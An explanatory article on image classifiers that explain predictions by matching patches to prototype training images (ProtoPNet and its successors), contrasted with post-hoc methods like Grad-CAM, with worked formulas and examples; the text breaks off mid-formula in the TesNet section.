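# Image classifiers that explain themselves by matching patches to training images, compared with post-hoc explanation

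## Explaining a classifier afterwards or building the explanation in

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as bird species. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their millions of constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but cannot usefully tell from them why the network classified one photograph as a sparrow and another as a wren. Researchers explain predictions in two ways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a classifier after training, and it does not affect the prediction. An ante-hoc model, also called interpretable by design, computes its prediction from the same quantities that it displays as its explanation.

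Some ante-hoc image classifiers compare patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs and use the similarity scores to determine the class. If the output is "clay-coloured sparrow", the user can see the training birds whose heads and wing bars raised the score. The alternative, an ordinary classifier with a post-hoc explanation added, is usually easier to build.

### From pixels to a class label

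Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe the standard classifier as a backbone function that turns the image into features, followed by a classifier head function that turns the features into a label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, used backbones that turn a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each of these 49 vectors is a latent patch. It corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square of the photograph, but pixels well outside the square also affect it because each layer of the backbone mixes neighbouring positions. The values of one feature at all 49 positions form a feature map.

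An ordinary head then throws the positions away. Global average pooling replaces each feature map k by its mean, m(k). The head multiplies every mean by a learned weight and adds up the products, which gives each class c a score:

S(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) · m(k)

Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, by the rule p(c) = exp S(c) / Σⱼ exp S(j). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

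A matching classifier needs a measure of how alike two feature vectors are. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0, but their squared Euclidean distance is 5. For vectors rescaled to length 1, squared Euclidean distance is twice cosine distance, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

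The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method is the simplest distance-based classifier. It stores the feature vector of every training image, finds the k stored vectors closest to that of the new image, and returns the most common label among them. If k is 20 and 13 of the neighbours are house wrens, the output is "house wren". The classifier has no class weights to inspect, because everything after the backbone is a vote among training images. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which match a new image directly to training images, start by ranking the training images by the distance between feature vectors.

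Four datasets recur in this literature. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. According to Wan and colleagues, it is the most widely used benchmark for visual explanation because it includes part and attribute annotations. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and Stanford Dogs has 20,580 of 120 breeds. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to musical instruments, and most backbones start from weights trained on it.

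### Explaining a finished classifier

Much post-hoc work on images produces saliency maps, which colour the regions of a picture that mattered for the prediction. The best-known method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "tiger cat". Grad-CAM takes the raw score for that class, before softmax, and computes its gradient with respect to every value in the last layer of feature maps, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the grid, so that each feature map k ends up with a single importance weight α(k). It then adds up the feature maps Aₖ, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, because a negative total marks a position that counts against the class:

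L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ α(k) · Aₖ(i,j))

The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for the VGG network, which the program enlarges to the size of the photograph and lays over it as a heatmap.

Grad-CAM is attractive because it leaves the classifier unchanged. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), required a network that ends in average pooling, so its users had to alter and retrain VGG-16, which raised its classification error on ImageNet from 30.38% to 33.40%. Grad-CAM left the error at 30.38% and located objects slightly better than CAM by the top-1 measure. In a later comparison of twelve heatmap methods on CUB, Wan and colleagues deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, and Grad-CAM tied for first on the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence.

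If a network ends in average pooling and one weighted sum, the importance weights equal the class weights up to a constant. Before the zeroing step, the heatmap is the class score divided among the positions, so a post-hoc explanation can be arithmetically exact. With more layers between the feature maps and the score, the importance weights are only a local linear approximation, and the explanation is no longer exact.

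Another post-hoc method explains a label by showing similar training images. It computes the new photograph's pooled feature vector with a finished classifier, finds the training images with the closest vectors, and shows them beside the label. A kNN classifier might show the same images, but it would also use them to choose the label. Here the label comes from the class weights, so swapping the displayed images for others would not change it. Later methods similarly add training patches to a finished classifier.

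### Faithful and convincing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the classifier at all. Their model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change. In one version of the test, they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, until no learned weights remained. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. In the other version, they randomised only a single layer. A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

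Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, showed no change however much of the network was randomised. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. Integrated gradients, which sums gradients over scaled versions of the input, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the values were no longer related to the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces images strikingly similar to some of these maps.

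The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is awkward because Selvaraju and colleagues had used that version in their user studies, where it helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The fine detail in those pictures came from Guided Backprop.

How much failing the test proves is debatable. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the images. Guided Backprop also passed on purpose-built tasks where each image combined several objects and only one determined the label. The test works best for ruling maps out, because a map that stays the same whatever the weights are cannot explain them, but one that changes with the weights may still give a wrong picture of what they do. Builders of ante-hoc models use the test too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a network designed to be interpretable patch by patch.

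*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A text generator trained on human-written justifications can justify a label very well even if the justification has no connection to how the classifier reached that label. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A faithful but implausible explanation can be useful. If a bird classifier has matched the foliage behind the bird, a faithful explanation shows foliage, and the user can see that the match is absurd. Plausibility is also an unreliable sign that the label is right. In the *HIVE* experiments (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which covered both post-hoc and ante-hoc methods, participants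 found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

### The argument for interpretable models, and the replies

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced such a model perfectly would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

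Even if an explanation model reproduces a classifier's outputs, it may not use the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in the US justice system to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race, so the simple model could fit well even if COMPAS never used race.

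These objections apply to explanations that are themselves predictive models. Grad-CAM makes no predictions, so "wrong in one case out of ten" has no direct meaning for it. Rudin objects that saliency maps leave out too much. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show where the evidence lies, but not what about a dog's face would count as evidence for a flute.

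Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate. One reason to expect other such cases is that finite data usually admit many models of nearly equal accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, and a large set probably contains an interpretable model. This is a conjecture, and most of the supporting evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, whereas a pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin relies on the prototype networks that Chen, Rudin and colleagues developed, and says they are approximately as accurate as the networks they derive from. Rudin grants that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, but thinks the extra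 effort is worthwhile where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or harm their health.

Not everyone accepts the point about accuracy. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still assumes that non-interpretable models typically do better at image classification. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, cites several studies in which prototype models match black boxes, but with more complex architectures and training. These studies suggest that the gap can be closed, but only with extra work that an ordinary classifier doesn't require.

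That work matters more in practice than the argument about trade-offs suggests. According to Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), companies use off-the-shelf general-purpose models and think about explanation later, and many lack the staff to build anything else. Researchers on interpretable models are therefore always catching up with the latest black box. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that post-hoc methods are the only option for a system that already exists or that its users cannot look inside.

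Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues against Rudin that science relies on idealisations that are strictly false, and that an approximate explanation can likewise yield knowledge if its users know its limits and test what it suggests. In Oh's example, a study of pancreatic tissue, attribution maps led researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the hormone-producing islets, which was significantly smaller in patients with type 2 diabetes. The example supports Oh's argument, but only because the researchers followed the maps with a measurement. Someone who has to accept or reject a single label usually can't do this, so an unfaithful map is misleading to them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports critics as saying that any correspondence between explanation and model is a matter of chance. That claim goes too far, and Grad-CAM's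 response to randomised weights is evidence against it.

Ante-hoc explanations can also be unfaithful or incomplete. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) write the ideal as e = f, meaning that the explanation is the model. A prototype is a stored feature vector that stands for a typical part of a class, and they add that the picture shown for it is not guaranteed to meet this ideal, because a separate step converts the vector back into pixels. They also note that the explanations leave out all the calculations inside the backbone. Madsen and colleagues raise the same problem for interpretable networks in general, which often constrain only one part of the architecture. A matching classifier can therefore show correctly that two latent patches are close together without explaining why the backbone put them there.

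### How the field divides its methods, and where matching came from

Wan and colleagues sort explanation methods by intent, object, presentation and methodology. Intent separates passive (post-hoc) methods, which explain a trained model, from active (ante-hoc) ones, which build interpretability into it. The object may be one image, a class or the whole model, and the presentation may be a heatmap, a decision tree or an example from the training set, among other forms. Methodology separates explanations based on correlations from those based on intervening in the model or working out what would have happened with a different input. Grad-CAM is passive and explains one image with a heatmap, whereas prototype networks are active and present examples. Wan and colleagues rate passive methods as easy to use but limited in fidelity, and active methods as more faithful but harder to use, though they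 describe these ratings as tendencies, not measurements. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers on models that compare image parts with prototypes, and judge that such models are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc methods.

Classifying images by typical parts is older than the networks that now do it. In the "bag of visual words" systems of the 2000s, a fixed formula called SIFT described small patches of each image, a clustering step grouped the descriptions into a vocabulary of typical patches, and a classifier worked from counts of how often each one occurred. Chen and colleagues point out that the features, the vocabulary and the classifier came from separate steps, so the classifier's mistakes could not be used to improve the features. In 2018 Oscar Li, Rudin and their co-authors built the comparison with typical examples into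 a neural network and trained everything together. Their prototypes stood for whole images, and a second network, the decoder, turned the prototypes' feature vectors back into pictures for the user. The decoder failed to produce realistic pictures on natural photographs. Chen and colleagues dropped it in their own network, ProtoPNet, where each prototype stands for part of an image and is the feature vector of a patch from a real training photograph.

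## How a network classifies with learned prototypes

Later prototype networks build on ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Elhadri and colleagues use to introduce the whole family. It consists of a backbone, a layer that compares the image with stored prototypes, and a last layer that turns the comparisons into class scores. The bird photographs used for training are labeled only with species names. Nobody marks the heads or wings, so training alone determines which parts of a bird become prototypes.

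### From a photograph to a class score

Chen and colleagues built the backbone from the convolutional layers of a standard network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet. They added two layers of 1 × 1 convolutions, which recompute the vector at each grid position from that position alone. A sigmoid after the second layer maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is the 7 × 7 grid of latent patches, with D numbers in each.

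Each of the 200 species in CUB has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. A prototype is also a vector of D numbers, so the network can measure its distance from any latent patch. If d² is the squared Euclidean distance between patch z and prototype p, their similarity is

sim(z, p) = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21. A squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, 0.1 gives 2.40, 1 gives 0.69 and 10 gives 0.10. The score rises steeply near the prototype and hardly changes far from it. It never falls to zero, so a prototype with no real counterpart in the photograph still adds a little.

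Comparing one prototype with all 49 latent patches produces its activation map. The network keeps only the largest value on the map:

g(p) = max over z of sim(z, p)

In Chen and colleagues' introductory example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Each score is the maximum of the 49 values in an activation map, and the network discards the other 48 values and the position of the maximum. A head prototype can therefore get its score from a patch on the tail, and several prototypes can get theirs from the same patch. The activation map is kept only to show the user which region matched.

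Unlike a class activation map, each of these maps shows which regions of the image resemble a single prototype, regardless of how much that resemblance affects any class's score.

A single photograph requires 2,000 × 49 = 98,000 distances. The official code computes them by expanding the square:

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·p + ‖p‖²

The middle term is an ordinary convolution with the prototypes as filters, which graphics processors compute very quickly. People reading the code can mistake this convolution for the similarity itself. One user did so in *Similarity or distance?*, a question on the forum for the PyTorch software library, and could not find the distance.

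The last layer multiplies each of the 2,000 similarity scores by a weight and adds up the products for each class c:

S(c) = Σⱼ w(c,j) · g(pⱼ)

There is no constant term, so the whole score comes from comparisons with prototypes. *Beyond L₂* (2026) treats several prototype networks as sharing this last step and differing in how they measure similarity.

### Two woodpeckers

Chen and colleagues show the full calculation for one photograph, which the network classified as a red-bellied woodpecker. The red-cockaded woodpecker is the alternative. For each species they list the three prototypes that contributed most:

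| Class | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | | Total for the class | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | | Total for the class | 16.886 |

Beside each line, the user sees the prototype, the training photograph it comes from, and its activation map on the new photograph. The totals are the class scores that enter the softmax, so the table shows the last steps of the network's computation. If these were the only two classes, the 15.85-point gap would give the red-cockaded woodpecker a probability of about one in 7.6 million.

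The three matches listed for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929 points, about half of its total. The three for the red-cockaded woodpecker make up 41% of its total. The complete list is exact, but someone who sees only the top three matches misses nearly half of the evidence for the winning class and most of the evidence for the losing class.

The weights are all close to 1, so the difference between the species' scores comes almost entirely from the similarities. If ε is 0.0001, a similarity of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, and 2.452, the best red-cockaded match, corresponds to about 0.094. The second squared distance is about 67 times the first, but its similarity is still more than a third as high because the logarithm compresses the difference.

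The same kind of table shows why the network made a mistake. In the 2018 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues show a Wilson's warbler that the network misclassified as a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. The bird's wing matched prothonotary prototypes, and its head also scored higher against a prothonotary head than against the heads stored for its own species. An ornithologist could look at those heads and disagree with the match. In their example of a common tern, the score for common tern is only slightly higher than the score for black tern, and the difference comes from the wings.

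### Training: pulling patches towards prototypes

The prototypes begin as random vectors. In the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer stays fixed. The quantity it minimises is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual cost for classifiers: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The other two terms shape the space in which the network measures distances. Let P(y) be the set of prototypes that belong to class y, and let the n training images xᵢ have labels yᵢ. The cluster cost is

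Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min over pⱼ in P(yᵢ) of [ min over patches z of xᵢ of ‖z − pⱼ‖² ]

and the separation cost is

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min over pⱼ not in P(yᵢ) of [ min over patches z of xᵢ of ‖z − pⱼ‖² ]

For each photograph, the cluster cost penalises the squared distance between the closest pair of a latent patch and a prototype of the correct species. The separation cost does the same for prototypes of all other species, but with a minus sign, so training pushes the closest pair apart. In the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues weighted the cluster cost by λ₁ = 1 and the separation cost by λ₂ = 0.1 for 224 × 224 photographs. If a photograph's closest correct prototype is at a squared distance of 0.02 and its closest incorrect one is at 0.5, the two weighted costs add 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.03 to the total.

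The cluster and separation costs serve the explanation as well as the accuracy. A network trained on cross-entropy alone could place its prototypes anywhere that gives useful scores, even far from every patch of every bird. "This patch looks like that prototype" would then be a poor description of how the network classifies. The cluster cost makes the description more accurate by encouraging at least one patch of each photograph to lie near a prototype of its class. The separation cost favours parts characteristic of one species over parts that many species share.

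Neither term requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ. The cluster cost involves only the closest pair, so one good prototype can keep it low for every photograph of the species, while the cross-entropy guides the other nine. Some prototypes end up as duplicates. In the common tern example, the second and third prototypes are the same patch of the same training photograph, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues regard this as harmless because one prototype with a weight of 2.646 would give the same score. The arithmetic is right, but a user who sees the patch listed twice may count it as two reasons.

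During this stage, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The intention is that a patch too close to another species' prototype should lower the score of the correct species. The negative weights do less than they seem to, however. Let A(c) be the summed similarity of class c's own ten prototypes, and T the sum over all 2,000. Then

S(c) = A(c) − 0.5 · (T − A(c)) = 1.5 · A(c) − 0.5 · T

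T is the same for every class, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The network therefore gives the same probabilities as it would with weights of 1.5 and 0. A patch that resembles another species still lowers a species' probability, but only by raising the other species' score.

Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set from about 30 photographs per species to about 1,200 by rotating, skewing, distorting and mirroring them. In the 2018 version, they first trained only the two added layers and the prototypes for five epochs (passes through the training set). They then trained the whole backbone as well for another five at a lower learning rate, with one final epoch at a tenth of those rates.

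To check whether the patches had clustered as intended, Chen and colleagues looked up the prototypes nearest to a photograph and the patches nearest to a prototype. The patches closest to one prototype all showed the white chest of a parakeet auklet, and those closest to another all showed the body of a lazuli bunting. Matches to a different species also made sense. For example, one of the prototypes nearest to a cardinal was the body of a summer tanager, which is also red. Chen and colleagues chose these examples and say they did not try to measure interpretability, so the examples don't show what share of the 2,000 prototypes a person would recognise as a bird part.

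In a public review of Chen and colleagues' paper for the NeurIPS conference, one reviewer asked how they chose ten prototypes per class, since people probably look at fewer regions, and whether they had tried anything besides Euclidean distance. In 2026, Moffett, Willard and colleagues reported in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that using a similarity based on angles instead of Euclidean distance makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. Two of them, Barnett and Rudin, had also worked on ProtoPNet.

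### Projection: making each prototype a real patch

After the first stage a prototype is still just a point in the space of features. It may lie close to many training patches without coinciding with any of them, and there is no picture of it to show. Projection replaces it by the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of its own class:

pⱼ ← the z in Zⱼ with the smallest ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Here Zⱼ contains all latent patches from the training photographs of pⱼ's class. The code package that accompanies Chen, Li and colleagues' paper, *ProtoPNet*, searches only the original photographs, not the distorted copies. With about 30 photographs per species and 49 patches in each, a prototype has roughly 1,470 candidates.

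The restriction to one class is necessary because the network counts each prototype as evidence for a particular species. Without it, the network could match a prototype for the Lincoln's sparrow to a patch of a Henslow's sparrow, and the user would see that patch presented as a typical part of a Lincoln's sparrow.

Projection is the most important training step for the explanation. It makes the stored vector identical to the feature vector of a patch that a person can look at, so no decoder is needed to generate a picture. How to draw that patch in pixels is a separate problem. The two vectors stay identical only if the backbone does not change. If training adjusted the backbone after the last projection, the same photograph would produce different latent patches and the prototype would no longer match its source, so the final stage of training changes only the last layer.

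### How far projection can change a prediction

Moving 2,000 prototypes at once could spoil a trained classifier. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for a photograph that the network classified correctly before projection. Write b for a prototype before projection and a for the same prototype afterwards, and let z be the latent patch of the photograph that is nearest to b. The theorem assumes the following:

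- For every prototype, z is still the nearest patch after projection.
- For some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1) · ‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- For the same δ, each prototype of any other class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ · ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
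- The last layer has a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class, and 0 between a prototype and any other class.

The score of the correct class then falls by at most

Δmax = m · log((1+δ)(2−δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. If the top two scores were at least 2Δmax apart before projection, the predicted label does not change.

With ten prototypes per class, Δmax is about 6.93 when δ is close to 0 or 1 and peaks at 8.11 when δ = 0.5. The guarantee therefore requires a gap of at least 13.9 to 16.2 points, depending on δ. A gap of 13.9 means that the network gave the correct class about a million times the probability of the runner-up. With the first-stage weights of 1 and −0.5, differences between class scores are 1.5 times as large, so the gap must be at least 20.8 points.

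The examples in the two versions of the paper give a sense of how large these gaps are, although they come from finished networks with different weights in the last layer. The woodpecker's gap of 15.85 would be enough for some values of δ. A Lincoln's sparrow in the 2018 version scored 22.749 against 14.891 for a Henslow's sparrow. That gap of 7.86 is too small, because the network had twelve prototypes per class and the theorem then requires at least 16.6. The theorem gives no guarantee for the common tern, whose scores were nearly equal.

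The assumptions about distance are also demanding. At δ = 0.5, projection may move a prototype of the correct class by at most 22% of its distance from the photograph's nearest patch. If that distance is 0.04, the prototype may move by only 0.009. Closer matches therefore leave less room for projection, and the condition has to hold for all ten prototypes of the correct class. The theorem also requires ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ), which means each of the ten must have a reasonably close match in the photograph, so a photograph in which the bird's head is hidden could fail on this condition alone.

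The theorem is weak partly because its proof bounds the change loosely. With ten prototypes, Δmax falls only to 6.93 as δ approaches 0, even though the assumptions then hardly allow the prototypes to move. The same assumptions give a much tighter bound. The distance between z and the prototype can grow by a factor of at most √(1+δ), so the squared distance grows by a factor of at most 1+δ. The similarity then falls by at most log(1+δ), because the numerator in the formula also grows, which can only reduce the fall. For ten prototypes and δ = 0.1, the correct class can lose at most 0.95 points, compared with 7.37 under the theorem's bound. The same reasoning limits any other class's gain to 1.0 point, so a gap of about 2 would be enough, instead of the 14.7 that the theorem requires.

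So projection is safer than the published numbers suggest, provided that the prototypes move very little. That depends on the particular trained network, and no theorem can settle it in advance. Anyone who has the network can measure its accuracy before and after projection, which is easier than checking the assumptions for each photograph. The theorem does explain why the cluster cost helps. Training that gathers patches tightly around the prototypes leaves a real patch near each one, so projection moves it only a short distance.

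### Refitting the last layer and removing background

The last stage adjusts the weights w(c,j) and leaves everything else as it is. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ · Σ over c, Σ over pⱼ not in P(c), of |w(c,j)|

with λ = 0.0001 in the 2018 version. The second term penalises any weight between a prototype and a class to which it does not belong. There are 398,000 such weights among the 400,000 in the layer, and they all start at −0.5. A penalty on absolute values drives most of them to about zero. With the backbone and the prototypes fixed, the problem is convex, which means that it has no inferior local minimum in which the optimisation could get stuck. The refit also wins back accuracy after projection.

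Chen and colleagues want these weights to be zero to avoid reasoning by elimination, in which a bird belongs to one species because it does not look like another. With negative weights, a complete explanation would also consist mainly of tiny subtractions. If each of the 1,990 prototypes of other species had a similarity of only 0.1 and a weight of −0.5, together they would take 99.5 points off the score, more than the ten prototypes of the correct species could add even if they all matched exactly. Once those weights are near zero, about ten lines of the explanation account for nearly the whole score. Removing the negative weights loses little, because larger positive weights could reproduce their effect on the predicted label.

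Some prototypes show no bird. In one example from the 2018 version, the green background in a photograph of a downy woodpecker matches the green backgrounds in photographs of a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. Chen and colleagues point out that such a match carries some information, since a green background suggests a woodland bird rather than a seabird, but that it can also cause mistakes, because many species live in the woods. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, attribute some of these prototypes to the separation cost used in training. This cost pushes prototypes of different classes as far as possible from the boundary between them, and a patch of background can lie far from that boundary.

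Pruning removes prototypes that show background, such as foliage, which looks much the same behind many species. For each prototype, the program finds the nearest latent patches in the training set. If they come from a mixture of species, the prototype probably shows something that the species share, and the program deletes it. By default, *ProtoPNet ICW1*, a re-implementation by other programmers, deletes a prototype if fewer than three of its six nearest patches belong to its own class. The program then refits the last layer for another 100 iterations. Pruning has to come after projection, which sets the prototypes' final positions.

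Wang and colleagues likewise describe pruning as a way to remove background prototypes that do not discriminate between classes. This aim does not cover background that helps tell classes apart. If the photographs of one seabird all showed the same grey water, a prototype of that water would have neighbours from only that species, so pruning would keep it. The prototype would also help the network classify test photographs taken in the same places. The explanation would correctly show that the network relies on water, but the user would have to notice this.

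### Prototypes that take part in the computation

One could produce a similar display more simply by training an ordinary classifier, using an attention map to find the regions it relies on, and searching the training set for patches that resemble them. The user would again see part of the new bird beside part of one from the training set. However, Chen and colleagues argue that prototypes found this way, after training, would play no part in the model's computation.

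Deleting a prototype changes the network's class scores, whereas deleting patches retrieved after classification would not. In the woodpecker example, deleting the first red-bellied prototype lowers that class's score by 7.669, to 25.067, and the label stays the same. Deleting all three listed prototypes lowers the score to 15.807, below the red-cockaded woodpecker's 16.886, so the network would no longer classify the bird as red-bellied.

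An ordinary backbone may well still place the retrieved patches close to the patches of the new photograph, and a display that presented them only as close would be accurate. It could not show how many points each resemblance added to a class's score, because the classifier did not use these resemblances to compute the score.

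## Later prototype networks and their link to training images

Projection gives each prototype in a finished ProtoPNet the exact feature vector of the training patch shown to the user, and the network compares that vector with new photographs. Later designs share prototypes between classes, give them movable parts or space them differently, and some leave out projection. A program can still find and display the training patch nearest to an unprojected prototype. However, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that the patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype, in which case it is a poor guide to what the network compares with new photographs.

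According to Ma and colleagues, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, ProtoTree, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet all keep ProtoPNet's projection step. They use different patches as prototypes than ProtoPNet does, and their prototypes affect the class scores differently.

### Fewer prototypes, shared between classes

Each of ProtoPNet's prototypes belongs to one species, so if ten species have a black wing, the network may need ten black-wing prototypes. ProtoPShare merges prototypes across classes. Wang and colleagues describe the merging as data-dependent, meaning that the training images determine which prototypes to combine. ProtoPool starts with a small, fixed number of prototypes and learns which classes use which ones. This assignment is differentiable, meaning that it varies smoothly with adjustable numbers, so gradient descent can train it along with the rest of the network. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta,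 Schlötterer and colleagues count 400 prototypes in ProtoPShare and 202 in ProtoPool for CUB.

ProtoPool also subtracts the mean of the activation map from its maximum, so a prototype that matches every part of a photograph equally well scores about zero.

When two species share a prototype, the patch shown as evidence for one may come from a photograph of the other, because each prototype's picture still comes from a single photograph. This doesn't happen in ProtoPNet. The display is accurate because the network uses the same vector for both species, but the user has to know that the patch represents a feature rather than a species.

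Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arrange the prototypes in a binary decision tree, called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype p. The network finds the latent patch z* of the photograph that is nearest to p and sends the photograph to the right with probability

P(right) = exp(−‖z* − p‖)

and to the left with the remaining probability. A distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 for the right branch, and a distance of 1 gives 0.37. Every leaf of the tree has its own probabilities for the 200 species. The network multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf and uses the products as weights to average the leaves' predictions.

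A tree of height 9 has 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. Many leaves end up with nearly the same probability for every species. Pruning removes those in which no species exceeds 1%, and about 202 prototypes remain. The network can follow only the most probable path, which gives the same label as averaging over all leaves for 99.9% of test images. The explanation then contains 8.3 prototypes on average and at most nine.

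One of these paths identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Chen and colleagues tried to keep such reasoning by elimination out of ProtoPNet. Nauta and colleagues welcome it because they consider it closer to how people reason and because it allows the model to use fewer prototypes. Reasoning by elimination is harder to check, though, because no patch of the new photograph can show that a stripe is missing.

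ProtoTree needs projection only once, after training, and searches the photographs of all species because no prototype belongs to a class. On CUB, the prototypes were on average 0.002 away from the nearest training patch, and replacing them with those patches changed accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. A shift of 0.002 changes the probability of going right by at most about 0.2%. These measurements show that projection is harmless in practice for ProtoTree, which ProtoPNet's theorem could not guarantee. The routing formula helps to explain why the prototypes were so close to training patches. A photograph goes right with near certainty only if the prototype almost coincides with one of its patches, so training moves prototypes towards real patches without a separate cluster cost.

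An exact link to a training patch also exposes bad prototypes. For example, one branching point separates grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the training photographs usually show the terns against sky or water.

### Movable parts and better-spaced prototypes

When a bird turns its head, the distances between its beak, eye and throat in the photograph change, and a prototype that covers several grid positions in a fixed arrangement cannot adjust to this. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) builds each prototype from vectors that start in a 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 arrangement. For each new photograph, a small function predicts from the features how far each vector should move. The network then compares every vector with the features at its new position and adds up the results. All the vectors have the same length, so the sum is the cosine similarity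 between the whole prototype and the whole set of matched features.

The predicted positions usually fall between grid points, so the network has to blend the four surrounding latent patches. Ordinary averaging would shorten the vectors. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of the entries and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and keeps the length at 1. Because of this blending, a part may match a mix of neighbouring patches rather than a single latent patch of the new photograph. Ma and colleagues also find that the parts of one deformable prototype tend not to belong together.

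TesNet discourages the duplicate prototypes that ProtoPNet's training allows. It adds a cost, which Wang and colleagues also use in their own network:

Σ over c of ‖P(c)ᵀP(c) − I‖²

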